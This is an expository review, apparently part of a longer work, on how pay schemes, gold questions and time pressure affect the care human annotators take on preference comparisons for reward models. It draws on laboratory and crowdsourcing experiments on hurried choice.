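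In preference annotation, the employer can count comparisons but cannot directly measure care on close pairs. Care takes time that could go to more comparisons, so a piece rate rewards annotators for taking less of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage an activity either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. If the employer cannot reward care on close pairs, the remaining option is to lower the piece rate and make up the difference with fixed pay. Annotators then give up less pay when they spend another minute on a pair.

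The argument does not rule out piece rates for annotation. Careless labels on obvious pairs are still mostly right, so the work would still have some value if annotators paid no attention to close pairs. The best contract could therefore include a piece rate, though a lower one than if the employer could measure care. The assumption that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus is also less safe for remote annotators than for office employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that people who work from home will receive more performance pay, because pay has to take the place of an employer's restrictions on other activities. Buyers of remote annotation therefore have a reason to use piece rates even if they know that doing so lowers quality.

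Their analysis also favors putting easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another with weaker ones. An annotation company could pay a piece rate for obvious pairs, with frequent checks, and an hourly wage for close ones. It would first have to sort the pairs, which it could do using the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers. But if the model had learned a bias towards long answers, it would sort some close pairs as obvious.

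### What gold questions can police

Gold questions are the usual way to attach a penalty to errors. If annotators cannot tell which items are gold questions, the expected penalty for an error is the share of gold questions multiplied by the loss for missing one. When one item in twenty is a gold question, an expected penalty of $4 requires a loss of $80 per missed gold question, on a task that pays $1. Few annotators would accept a fine of that size. Losing access to all future work could be an equally large loss, but it would also penalize careful people who miss a question by accident.

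Gold questions also have to be obvious pairs, because on a close pair a careful annotator with unusual taste might fail while someone who guesses passes half the time. The penalty therefore applies to the pairs where haste does the least damage. An annotator who has read both answers and sees no clear winner can infer that the pair is probably not a gold question. The expected penalty then falls towards zero, and the profitable choice is to guess and move on.

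Suppose a batch has 100 comparisons at $1 each. Ten are gold questions with a utility difference of 3, and the other 90 are ordinary pairs with a difference of 0.5. An annotator who reads everything but uses a boundary of 0.75 has a 90% chance of answering all ten gold questions correctly. Doubling the boundary to 1.5 raises that chance to 99.9% and accuracy on the ordinary pairs from 68% to 82%, but it adds about two hours and six minutes to the batch. If the annotator values time at $15 an hour, the extra care costs about $31 and improves the chance of a perfect score by 10 percentage points. A bonus for a perfect score would have to exceed $300, three times the pay for the whole batch, to make the extra care worthwhile.

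### A payment rule based on gold questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* analyzes this kind of bonus mathematically. The company cannot see an annotator's effort, so it estimates effort from the answers to n gold questions. It pays everyone a base amount and adds a bonus for annotators whose estimated effort is above a cutoff. In one version of the model, effort is the share of items the annotator does not label at random. In another, it is the choice sensitivity in the Bradley–Terry formula, on a scale from 0 to 1.

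The annotator knows the rule and chooses the effort that best serves their own interests. They dislike risk, and each further increase in effort is at least as burdensome as the last. The company gains from better labels, but by less and less as quality rises. The model also assumes that annotators put the same effort into gold questions as into ordinary items, and that all of them would agree on the gold answers if they tried.

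The main theorem is that some combination of cutoff, base pay and bonus leads the annotator to choose exactly the effort the company would choose if it could observe effort directly. But annotators can reduce their effort until they are only just above the cutoff, so the chance that a good annotator misses the bonus through bad luck falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. If effort were fixed, that chance would fall exponentially with n. When annotators adjust their effort, going from 100 gold questions to 400 reduces it to about 44% of its former level.

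This matters because people who dislike risk need higher pay to accept an uncertain bonus. The company's loss from not seeing effort shrinks at the same slow rate. Basing pay on the average score on the gold questions would reduce the loss faster, in proportion to 1/n, but the paper argues for the cutoff because it gives the company clearer control over effort.

The paper recommends a few tens of gold questions, up to about a hundred. It suggests that the company choose them by scoring all the candidate pairs with a reward model and taking those on which the model is most certain. In most of six preference datasets, one such model agreed with the recorded preference on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. The questions should also look like ordinary items, because annotators who can recognize them will make an effort only on those.

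These two requirements conflict, because the pairs on which a reward model is most certain are much easier than the rest. Such pairs are ideal if the company wants to detect random clicking, but less useful if it wants to measure choice sensitivity. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair is most informative about choice sensitivity when a fully committed annotator has about a 92% chance of choosing the better answer. A pair on which that chance is 99.99% provides only about a fiftieth as much information.

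The test in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* used pairs of this kind. Ninety people on Prolific each chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons. They received £1, plus £0.50 if they answered both gold questions correctly. For half of them, the gold questions were ordinary pairs on which a reward model put the probability of the preferred answer above 99.99%. The others saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. The remaining seven pairs were also clear, with the model's estimate above 90%.

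Among people given ordinary-looking gold questions, those who passed chose the recorded answer on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With the explicit instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap between those who passed and those who failed was therefore 11.1 points with the ordinary-looking questions and 7.0 with the explicit instructions. With 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, the four-point difference between these gaps could easily be chance.

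The experiment shows more about identifying careful annotators than about motivating them. Both groups could earn the same bonus, and there was no group without one, so the experiment cannot show whether the bonus improved anyone's work. It also included no close pairs. The bonus was small by the standard of the earnings formula. For someone who could not recognize the gold questions, a mistake carried a two-in-nine chance of losing £0.50, an expected loss of about 11 pence. That equals the base pay for one comparison, as in the weak $1 case in the earlier table.

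### Hourly pay and quotas

Under an hourly wage, an annotator earns the same per hour at every decision boundary and so gains nothing by hurrying. For close pairs, this is an improvement on an unchecked piece rate. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is why a worker on a fixed wage can follow the employer's wishes about quality.

But the wage does not reward care. An annotator can earn it while thinking hard, skimming slowly or looking at something else, so the result depends on how much the annotator cares about the work and on what the employer can observe. The employer also bears the cost of slow work, which under a piece rate falls on the annotator. Gold questions can protect against complete neglect here too, but they have the same weakness on close pairs. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that employers who find performance hard to measure often rely on restrictions, such as limits on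 outside activities during working hours, instead of incentives.

A common restriction is a quota, which can make annotators rush again. If reading a pair takes two minutes, a quota of 10 comparisons an hour leaves four minutes to decide, enough for 92% accuracy at a utility difference of 0.5. A quota of 20 leaves one minute and lowers accuracy to 74%, and a quota of 25 lowers it to 66%. At 30 an hour, reading takes up all the time, so annotators have to skim or guess. Unlike a piece rate, though, a quota gives annotators no reason to go faster once they meet it.

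## Laboratory experiments on hurried choice

When an annotator answers quickly and gets a pair wrong, a log of the work cannot show whether haste caused the error. The annotator may have hurried because the topic was dull, or may have known little about it. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who has to hurry. The experiments closest to preference annotation use choices between snacks, lotteries or sums of money, which also have no answer key.

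### Snack choices under two instructions

Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, had eight students at the California Institute of Technology choose between snack foods in two sessions. They asked the students to choose as quickly as possible in one session and only when sure in the other. Neither session had a deadline, so each student decided how much to hurry.

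The students ate nothing for three hours beforehand, so that they would care about the food. They began each session by rating 50 snacks, such as potato chips and candy bars, on a five-point scale. They then made 750 choices, each between two randomly drawn snacks they had rated differently. Pictures of both snacks appeared for 20 milliseconds, one on each side of the screen, and the students chose by looking towards the side where their preferred snack had been. After the experiment, they had to eat the snack they had chosen in one randomly drawn round, which gave them a reason to choose well. A choice counted as accurate if the student picked the snack they had rated higher.

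| | Careful session | Quick session |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.2% | 75.7% |
| Mean response time | 574 ms | 426 ms |
| Mean response time, closest pairs | 616 ms | 433 ms |
| Mean response time, easiest pairs | 517 ms | 401 ms |
| Mean fitted boundary | 0.102 | 0.060 |
| Mean fitted drift per rating point | 0.123 | 0.127 |

Accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points when the students were told to hurry. If we treat all the pairs as equally hard, this is a drop of about 30% in choice sensitivity. With only eight students, the difference in accuracy could be chance (p = .09), although the difference in response time is clearer (p = .007). Six students became less accurate, by 5 to 22 points, and the other two became more accurate, one of them by 14 points. The students who sped up more did not always lose more accuracy. One was only 17 milliseconds faster in the quick session but 8 points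 less accurate, while another was 93 milliseconds faster and no less accurate.

Hurrying saved 183 milliseconds on the closest pairs and 116 on the easiest, as the drift-diffusion model predicts when people lower their boundary.

The boundaries that Milosavljevic and colleagues fitted to the data fell for all eight students, while the average drift hardly changed. The students therefore seem to have gathered evidence about as efficiently as before but settled for less of it, like the people who judged moving dots for Palmer and colleagues. The average boundary may have fallen further than the published table shows, because the individual values listed for the careful session average 0.116, not the published 0.102. One student's value in that session, 0.255, is more than twice anyone else's.

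The fitted drift also varied more from one choice to the next in the quick session, though the evidence is weak (p = .09). Milosavljevic and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry estimate each snack's value less precisely. The model does not explain everyone's behavior. For the student whose accuracy rose by 14 points, the fitted boundary fell by more than half and the drift also fell. Both changes should have made the student's choices worse.

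This experiment also gives less support to falling boundaries than Bhui's test with moving dots. Letting the boundary fall during a decision improved the fit of the simplest drift-diffusion model, but not of a fuller version in which the drift and the starting point vary randomly between choices.

### Lottery choices with a price on each second

The main feature of a piece rate is that working slowly costs money, and an instruction to be quick leaves this out. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018), in *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time*, attached a monetary cost to each second. They recruited 112 students at the University of Konstanz to make 180 choices between two lotteries. Each lottery had two possible prizes, usually with chances of 90% and 10%, 75% and 25%, 60% and 40%, or 53% and 47%. The students had at most 15 seconds for each choice, and two lotteries drawn at random counted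 towards their pay.

In three of the four groups, each round also started with €3 in a "time account", from which the students lost 10, 30 or 100 cents for every second they took. The fourth group had no time cost. The account could not go below zero, so students in the 100-cent group lost nothing more by continuing after three seconds. The instructions described the scheme as a reward for speed, not as a fine for slowness. The students earned only €14.29 on average, so the researchers cannot have paid out the account for every round, and the expected cost of a second was much lower than the stated rates. Those rates are therefore not directly comparable with the two thirds of a cent that a second costs the skimming annotator in the earlier example.

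A choice between lotteries has no correct answer, because a cautious person may reasonably prefer a smaller but safer prize. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij therefore used people's choices to estimate both their attitudes to risk and the amount of random error. A choice counted as an error if it went to the lottery with the lower expected utility, which is the average utility of the prizes weighted by their chances. Counting errors this way comes close to measuring how consistent the choices were.

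The table gives the error rate for a pair with an average utility difference. The researchers report this rate for the groups with no time cost and the highest time cost. The other two error rates and the last two columns follow from their estimates. The last column uses the earlier result that, for near-ties, the information in a label is proportional to the square of choice sensitivity.

| Cost per second | Mean response time | Error rate on an average pair | Choice sensitivity, relative to no cost | Information per second, relative to no cost |
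|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 s | 24% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 cents | 1.77 s | 33% | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 30 cents | 1.70 s | 31% | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 100 cents | 1.30 s | 35% | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The highest time cost cut response times by more than half and choice sensitivity by almost half. The groups with a time cost made more choices per minute, but each choice was so much noisier that these groups supplied 12% to 32% less information per second.

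A cost of 10 cents cut the mean response time by 1.28 seconds, and raising it to 100 cents cut only another 0.47 seconds. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the 10-cent group really made more errors than the 30-cent group, but all three groups with a cost clearly made more errors than the group without one.

Hausfeld and Resnjanskij also tested how well some of each person's choices predicted the rest. They estimated preferences and error from 120 randomly selected choices, calculated the chance of a correct choice in the other 60, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The average chance was 71% in the group without a time cost, 67% in the 10-cent and 30-cent groups, and 62% in the 100-cent group.

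Their drift-diffusion estimates follow a similar pattern to the snack experiment. The boundary fell from 2.73 without a time cost to 1.34 at the highest price. The drift rose slightly, from 0.35 to between 0.40 and 0.48, though the rise was statistically clear only in the 30-cent group. The students may have concentrated harder when time was expensive. In the researchers' simulations, the lower boundary alone reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 63.2%. When they also allowed for the change in drift, it fell from 71.8% to 62.7%.

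This is the closest laboratory parallel to a piece rate, because every extra second costs the same amount whatever the pair. But the students received the prize from the lottery they chose, so their earnings formula included a penalty for errors as well as a cost of time. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij also found that errors were rarer when the payoffs were larger. An annotator on an unchecked piece rate has less reason to be careful than any of these students, and might well make more errors.

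Each price applied to only one session of 28 people, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the price from other differences between the sessions. The statistical tests ignore this problem and treat the students as independent. Still, it is unlikely that all three sessions with a time cost happened to attract hastier and more error-prone people than the one without.

People may also speed up when there is no penalty for taking longer. In a doctoral thesis, Bhui describes a real-effort laboratory task in which information about completion times affected how long people were willing to persevere. Once participants had taken longer than they expected, they valued their time much more highly and sped up, even though this made their work worse and reduced their earnings. An annotation platform that displays an expected time could therefore make annotators hurry even if it doesn't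 penalize them for exceeding it.

### Why slow answers look worse

In the lottery data, each extra second of response time went with a 1.4-point lower chance of choosing the better lottery. Taken alone, this might suggest that deliberation does harm, which seems to contradict the comparison between groups, in which the people who took longer made fewer errors.

The two results are consistent because hard pairs take longer and produce more errors. Suppose the careful and hurried annotators from the earlier drift-diffusion table each label equal numbers of close pairs, with a utility difference of 0.1, and obvious pairs, with a difference of 2. The careful annotator takes 2.23 minutes to decide on a close pair and is right 57% of the time, but takes only 0.75 minutes on an obvious pair and is almost always right. The careful annotator's slow answers are therefore much less accurate than the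 quick ones. Yet the careful annotator is right 79% of the time overall and the hurried one 74%, so taking more time improves accuracy.

A researcher could try to solve the problem by comparing only pairs of equal difficulty. When Hausfeld and Resnjanskij adjusted for the estimated utility difference, the link between time and errors almost disappeared, and each extra second was associated with only a 0.1-point lower chance of a correct choice. But this adjustment is imperfect, because an expected-utility formula does not capture everything that makes a choice hard for a particular person.

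They therefore used the price of time as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how long people take but does not otherwise affect whether they choose well. All four groups saw the same 180 pairs, so the price was unrelated to difficulty. They first predicted each response time from the price alone, which removed the variation in time due to pair difficulty, and then measured how accuracy changed with the predicted times.

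On this measure, an extra second raised the chance of a correct choice by 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on whether the researchers also adjusted for the utility difference. The raw data therefore give the wrong sign for the effect of time, and a pay scheme based on them would reward hurrying, which makes labels worse.

These estimates assume that the price affects accuracy only through time, but the rise in drift suggests that the price may also have made people concentrate harder. If so, concentration made up for some of the damage from hurrying, and the true benefit of an extra second is larger than estimated. The estimates are also averages for decisions that took between one and three seconds, so they cannot be extended to the fourth minute of an annotation, when further thought may add little.

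Psychologists have made a related mistake by treating quick choices as evidence of what people intuitively favor. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, argue that response times also depend on how easily people can tell the options apart. A quick choice of the generous option may mean only that the selfish option was not attractive enough to make the choice hard.

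In the careful session of the snack experiment, the slower students tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.66 across the eight students. Much of this correlation comes from one student, who was both the slowest, at 811 milliseconds, and the most accurate, at 97.8%. Without that student, the correlation is 0.35, and in the quick session it is close to zero. Eight people are too few to be conclusive, but the drift-diffusion model predicts a positive correlation if some people set higher boundaries than others.

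In each session, though, five of the eight students took longer on their wrong choices than on their right ones. An annotator's slowest answers may therefore be among their least reliable, even if slow annotators are more reliable than fast ones. Checks based on response time should compare different annotators' times on the same pairs, not one annotator's times on different pairs.

### Do people think too long about close pairs?

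Some experiments suggest that people would do better to decide faster when two options are close in value, because they spend too much time on choices where little is at stake.

Close pairs are hard to judge, but a wrong choice between them also loses little utility. On a pair with a utility difference of 0.1, the careful annotator in the earlier table takes 2.23 minutes to decide and raises the expected utility of the choice by 0.007 compared with guessing. On a pair with a difference of 0.75, the same annotator takes 1.62 minutes and raises it by 0.30, which is more than fifty times as much per minute.

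Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, report that participants did not spend more time on choices where a good decision was worth more, and spent too long on choices with little difference in reward. Cutting participants off when a decision took too long improved how they allocated their time. Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014), in *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, had earlier reported that people spend too long on choices between nearly equal options, and that a simple intervention made them better off.

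Hausfeld and Resnjanskij found the same pattern in their lottery data, where people took longer when the expected utilities were closer. They dispute that it shows irrationality. In their model, a person should stop deliberating when

utility difference × gain in accuracy per extra second = value of a second spent elsewhere

A smaller utility difference reduces the first term, because a wrong choice loses less utility. But each extra second may improve accuracy more on a hard choice than on an easy one, where the person is already nearly certain. If this effect is strong enough, a rational person spends longer on the harder choice. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij conclude, contrary to Krajbich, Oud and Fehr, that long response times on close pairs are not evidence against the standard economic account of rational choice.

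Their argument works for moderately hard pairs but not for the closest ones. Suppose a person knows how far apart two options are but not which is better, and decides in advance how long to think. If k and σ are 1 and there are no boundaries, the running total points to the better option with probability Φ(Δu√t) after t minutes, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the best thinking time if a minute is worth 0.02 units of utility.

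| Utility difference | Best thinking time | Accuracy at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 seconds | 50.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 minutes | 80% |
| 0.73 | 3.8 minutes | 92% |
| 2 | 1.7 minutes | 99.5% |

Hausfeld and Resnjanskij argue that a person should spend more time on a pair with a utility difference of 0.5 than on one with a difference of 2. A pair with a difference of 0.1 should get almost no time. The best time rises with the utility difference up to the point where the person is right 92% of the time, then falls. In both the snack and the lottery experiments, average accuracy was below 92% even without time pressure. So, at least for the harder pairs, a person who knew the utility differences in advance should have spent less time as the options got closer in utility.

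In practice, people do not know the utility difference in advance, so even an ideal decision-maker often takes longer on close pairs and lowers the decision boundary over time, as Fudenberg and colleagues showed. According to *Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs*, a conference paper, little is known about whether people adapt their boundaries this way.

The intervention is therefore better evidence than the response times that people think for too long. If they end up better off when someone else makes them stop, they had been deliberating too long by the standard of their own rewards. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij's model shows that long times on close pairs can be rational, but it does not explain why a cut-off would help. The students in Taylor and colleagues' experiments were also more careful than the reward rate justified, though they were judging dots, not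 choosing rewards. A defender of long deliberation could reply that measured rewards leave out people's discomfort with guessing.

A cut-off that helps someone choosing a snack may still harm a company that buys preference labels. Someone who picks the slightly worse of two nearly equal snacks loses almost nothing, but a company comparing two nearly equal chatbots needs many accurate judgments of close pairs to find out which is slightly better. The company has also already paid for the reading time, which made careful decisions on near-ties the better value in the earlier calculation. The cut-off makes more sense for companies that mainly want to avoid plainly worse answers.

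Under piece-rate pay with no quality checks, the tendency to overthink may even protect annotation quality to some extent, since it works against the incentive to click and move on. It is unclear how much of this tendency remains after hundreds of paid comparisons.

### When hurry changes which option wins

Hurry harms a reward model most when it systematically favors one sort of option over another, as a starting bias can.

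In their lottery experiment, Hausfeld and Resnjanskij found that people made more errors as the price of time rose, but did not consistently become more or less cautious about risk. They report that earlier experiments with fixed deadlines found either no effect on risk-taking or slightly more caution.

Choices between money now and more money later give a different result. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, describes an experiment by Lindner and Rose in which time pressure reduced present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate rewards. This is surprising if one thinks of hurried decisions as impulsive, since impulsive people should want the money sooner. Lindner and Rose explain the result by a change in attention, because under time pressure people looked relatively more at the size of the payments than at their dates. The review cautions that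 few studies have examined time pressure in such choices, and that researchers need to check what people look at before drawing conclusions.

*Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions* tests this type of choice with a design like the one Chen and Krajbich used for sharing money. In its first study, participants made 300 choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, such as 40 in 7 days or 60 in 30 days. They made 200 at their own pace, 50 within 2 seconds, and 50 after a forced wait of 10 seconds. "Latency" is the time at which a feature of the options, such as the amount or the delay, starts to influence the decision. If the amount starts to influence people earlier than the delay does, they will choose the larger payment more often under a short time limit, even though their preferences have not changed.

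The same mechanism could matter in annotation, where some features of an answer take effect long before others. The features that benefit may be those that are easiest to process. *Increased Preference and Value of Consumer Products by Attentional Selection* cites an earlier finding that consumers under time pressure prefer information that takes little mental effort to process and ignore information that takes more. In the paper's own first experiment, people who had previously looked for certain products among others later chose those products only slightly more often than the ones they had ignored, but much faster. Their speed seems to reflect earlier attention more than a strong preference, which complicates using response times to measure strength of preference.

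Hurried annotators who all judge by length and layout could agree with one another more often while judging the answers less well. A company that measured quality by agreement would mistake this for an improvement.

In an experiment reported in *Decision making*, hurried choices matched people's own ratings better than unhurried ones. The 60 participants rated 50 items by how pleasant they were to read, then, in a second questionnaire, selected the ones they would decide to do. Half were told to answer the second questionnaire quickly. On a scale where 30 is chance and 50 means always choosing the most pleasant item, the hurried group scored 42.8 and the other group 40.0 (p = .011).

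This is the opposite of the snack result, although both experiments compared choices with the participants' own ratings. One possible explanation is that the ratings captured more of what people cared about in the snack experiment. When someone chooses a snack to eat immediately, how much they want it is almost the only consideration. When they decide what to do, they may also think about duty or consequences, which takes time. Slow choices would then differ from the pleasantness ratings because people had considered more, not because they had made more mistakes.

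Whether hurry improves or damages accuracy therefore depends partly on how accuracy is defined. Quick judgments may work well if a developer wants a reward model to capture an answer's immediate appeal, but they leave out much of the evidence about whether the answer is still useful after the reader has checked it. Comparing annotators' hurried judgments with quick ratings they gave earlier would hide this loss, since both would rest on the same first impressions.

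### What carries over to long answers

Dzionara and Witzig (2024), in *Behavioral Time Choices in Speed-Accuracy Trade-offs*, note that research on this tradeoff has concentrated on movement and perception, with little evidence on more deliberate economic decisions. The snack and lottery experiments are closer to preference annotation than moving-dot tasks are. People compare two options by their own standards, close pairs are harder, and there is no outside authority on which option is right. In both experiments, people made more errors under time pressure, and their fitted boundaries fell by roughly half.

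Choices in these experiments are much faster than annotation. In the model of the snack experiment, seeing the pictures and moving the eyes account for 379 of the 574 milliseconds in the careful session, which leaves about a fifth of a second for deciding. Lottery choices took about three seconds without time pressure. Annotators in the studies described earlier took about one to seven minutes and may have spent most of that time reading.

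This difference affects how people hurry. Someone choosing between two snacks can save time only by deciding on less evidence, because the pictures disappear after 20 milliseconds. An annotator who has to read two 300-word answers saves much more by skipping text. In the lottery experiment, the estimated time for reading the screen and clicking did fall, from 1.25 seconds without a time cost to 0.87 at the highest cost. The fitted drift did not fall with it, so the students apparently lost little by reading faster. But a lottery is only a few numbers, which a person can take in at a glance. With long answers, skimming would probably lower the drift as well, and choice sensitivity would fall further than it did in the lottery experiment, though none of these experiments measured by how much.

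Memory also matters more with long answers. Two lotteries fit on one screen, so a person can look back and forth between them. An annotator who finishes the second answer may have forgotten details of the first, and is unlikely to reread it when in a hurry. If so, the second answer has an advantage or disadvantage unrelated to its quality. Randomizing the order would turn this effect into noise but not remove it.

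Practice, by contrast, would make hurrying less harmful in the experiment than in annotation. In a session of 750 choices, each student saw each of the 50 snacks about 30 times. Most of the snacks were already familiar, so students could rely on values they had learned long before the experiment. Annotators usually see each answer once and have to work out its value from scratch, so they have less to fall back on when time runs short. Annotators who know the subject well may be able to recognize a good answer quickly, so hurrying could do less damage to their judgments.

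Finally, the people choosing snacks and lotteries were choosing for themselves, while annotators judge answers on behalf of other people, often under written guidelines about what counts as helpful or accurate. An annotator who is unsure how to apply a guideline needs time to interpret it as well as to compare the two answers. Annotators in a hurry may stop consulting the guidelines and choose the answer they like better. Their choices could then remain consistent with their own taste while departing from the company's standard, and a test that compared the choices with the annotators' own ratings would not detect the problem.

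## Crowdsourcing experiments with time limits

Crowdworkers, who do short tasks online for pay, are more like the people who annotate for AI companies than the students in the laboratory experiments were. Several experiments have limited how long crowdworkers could look at an item or take to answer. Most of these tasks have right answers and take only seconds.

### Where extra time stops helping

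In *Feedback and Timing in a Crowdsourcing Game*, Freedman, Punjasthitkul and colleagues (2016) paid 214 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to play a sorting game. Each player saw 20 images and decided whether each one contained the thing named by a keyword. The researchers randomly assigned players a time limit for each answer.

| Time per image | Mean correct answers out of 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
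| 2 seconds | 16.2 | 81% |
| 4 seconds | 17.8 | 89% |
| 10 seconds | 19.3 | 97% |
| Unlimited | 19.3 | 96% |

Accuracy stopped improving with extra time somewhere between 4 and 10 seconds. By then players were getting almost everything right, so we can't tell from this game whether more time would help with harder images. Accuracy at 2 seconds may also have been lower partly because some players ran out of time before answering. Players given 2 seconds found the game more challenging than the others did, but they were just as interested in it and as willing to play again.

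Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, limited how long people could look at each photograph but not how long they could take to answer. They recruited 30 people on Prolific to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. Participants first studied 500 examples and had to identify 27 of 30 dogs correctly to continue. Each then labeled 250 new photographs, which stayed on screen for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, depending on their group.

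Accuracy was 88.3% at 0.1 seconds, 97.8% at 1 second and 96.0% at 2.5 seconds, counting two very similar terrier breeds as one. Lim and colleagues suggest that boredom may explain the slight drop at 2.5 seconds, but with ten people in a group, the drop could also be due to chance.

Photographs in which the dog looked small were hardest at every time limit. People identified 69% of them at 0.1 seconds, 95% at 1 second and 88% at 2.5 seconds. A short limit therefore lowers accuracy more on some photographs than on others, which can't be seen from the average accuracy.

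Lim and colleagues compared their results with CIFAR-10H, an existing dataset in which 2,571 people labeled low-resolution images of things like frogs and trucks without a time limit. The 1-second group was about as accurate as those people. This is weak evidence that a 1-second limit doesn't reduce accuracy, because the images, categories and platform were all different.

In CIFAR-10H, 2,425 people took longer on images they got wrong than on images they got right, and 118 did not. Lim and colleagues infer that people will get some images wrong however long they look, so a time limit does little harm. But the same pattern appeared in the lottery experiment, where extra time did help once the researchers controlled for difficulty.

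Combining several people's labels can keep accuracy high under a short time limit, but it leaves more items without a label. Lim and colleagues drew three people at random from a group and kept only the images on which a two-thirds majority agreed. The labels they kept were 99.6% accurate even at 0.1 seconds, but only 161 of the 250 images passed, compared with 212 at 1 second. In preference annotation, a rule like this would mostly discard close pairs.

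### Fixed viewing times and pay

Employers who pay a flat fee usually base it on an estimate of how long the task takes. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research in which the estimates were badly wrong. One employer paid 168% more than the workers' average time justified, and another paid 16% less than the intended minimum wage. Paying each person for the time they take would solve this problem but reward slow work.

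With a fixed viewing time, workers spend about the same time on each item, so a flat fee gives them similar hourly pay. The fixed time also removes most of the reward for skimming, because a worker who stops looking early still has to wait for the next item. Lim and colleagues recommend letting workers answer before the limit ends, which gives up this second advantage. Four of the ten people in their 2.5-second group had complained that the pace was too slow.

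Equal pay per hour is also less fair when the task is reading. Suppose a company shows two 300-word answers for 2.4 minutes, the reading time used earlier. An annotator who reads 150 words a minute finishes only 360 of the 600 words. That annotator earns the same as a faster reader but has to judge with less evidence and is more likely to fail a quality check. Lim and colleagues add that limits of several minutes would make it harder for workers to take breaks or switch tasks, and that workers should always be paid when a task expires.

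They also conclude that workers prefer shorter limits, but the evidence for this is poor. On a mood questionnaire, positive feelings exceeded negative ones by the widest margin in the 0.1-second group. They report a test statistic of 737 for the differences between groups, but with 30 people that statistic cannot exceed 29, so the test must have counted each person many times. Six of the ten people in the 0.1-second group wrote that the limit was too short. Each participant experienced only one limit, so none of them could compare different limits.

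### Time limits in relevance judging

Relevance judging is closer to preference annotation because it involves reading. A worker sees a description of what someone is searching for and decides how well a document fits it. Developers use these judgments to test search engines.

In a series of experiments for *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had workers in the United States and India grade documents on a four-point scale. The researchers used Cohen's κ to measure how well these grades agreed with those that trained assessors had given earlier. Without a time limit, the median judgment took 13 seconds.

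The paper's main conclusion is that time limits improve quality and that 25 to 30 seconds per document works best. Its detailed results suggest that the type of limit matters more than the length.

| Time to view each document | Agreement, US workers | Agreement, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Up to 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Up to 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

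When workers could finish early, a time limit made almost no difference to their agreement with the assessors. Agreement rose clearly only among US workers who had to view the document for the full 30 seconds. The fixed time probably helps because workers no longer gain by moving on early.

Very short limits did reduce quality. US workers' agreement was 0.39 with 3 seconds per document and 0.52 with 15 seconds. With 3 or 7 seconds, the typical worker answered only after the document had disappeared. Every worker started with the longest limit and ended with the shortest, so they had more practice when they faced the 3-second limit. The true loss from a short limit may therefore be larger.

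Maddalena and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed total of 150 seconds of viewing time per document among workers. They tried ten combinations, from 25 workers with 6 seconds each to 3 workers with 50 seconds each, and found the best agreement with five or six workers at 25 to 30 seconds. However, agreement for US workers was 0.60 at 21.5 seconds, 0.54 at 25, 0.61 at 30 and 0.54 at 37.5, so the best time is hard to distinguish from nearby ones. The 150 seconds also exclude the time each worker spends reading the search description. Counting it would make the short viewing times look worse, because they require more workers, much as fixed reading time did in the earlier calculation of information per hour.

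In Rahbariasl's (2018) laboratory study, *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, 48 people each judged 120 newspaper articles on six topics, with 15, 30 or 60 seconds per article. Shorter limits made people faster, and the differences in quality were again small, and not statistically significant.

For half of the topics, Rahbariasl's participants saw a single paragraph instead of the whole article. They judged paragraphs faster than articles and at least as accurately. But the software that picked the paragraphs was trained on official relevance judgments, which are good evidence of what a relevant passage looks like. Showing only a paragraph would also be risky in preference annotation, because the paragraph may show an answer's topic but leave out the answer's worst mistake.

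### Building an error–time curve

A company can measure how errors fall as workers get more time, instead of testing only a few limits. Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015) propose this in *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves* as a way to find how much work a task takes and a fair price for it.

The researcher picks at least seven time limits, from far too short to generous, and has ten or more workers do items with known answers under each one. The researcher randomizes the order of the limits, and the form stops accepting answers when the time runs out. The researcher then plots the error rate at each limit and fits an S-shaped curve. In one example, workers failed 95% of the time with a 1-second limit and 10% of the time with a limit of about 2.5 seconds.

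Cheng and colleagues summarize the curve in two ways, one of which is the time at which the error rate falls to 10%. Multiplying that time by a target wage gives a price for the task. Workers needed 5.5 seconds to reach 90% accuracy at finding a spelling error in a sentence, which comes to about 1.8 cents at $12 an hour. When they chose their own pace, they took 10.9 seconds on average. The time people choose to take can be a poor basis for pay, because some rush and others take longer than they need.

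The other summary is the area under the curve, in seconds, with errors rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A larger area means people need more time to do the task well. Across ten common types of task, the area matched workers' own rankings of difficulty better than completion time or a standard workload questionnaire did.

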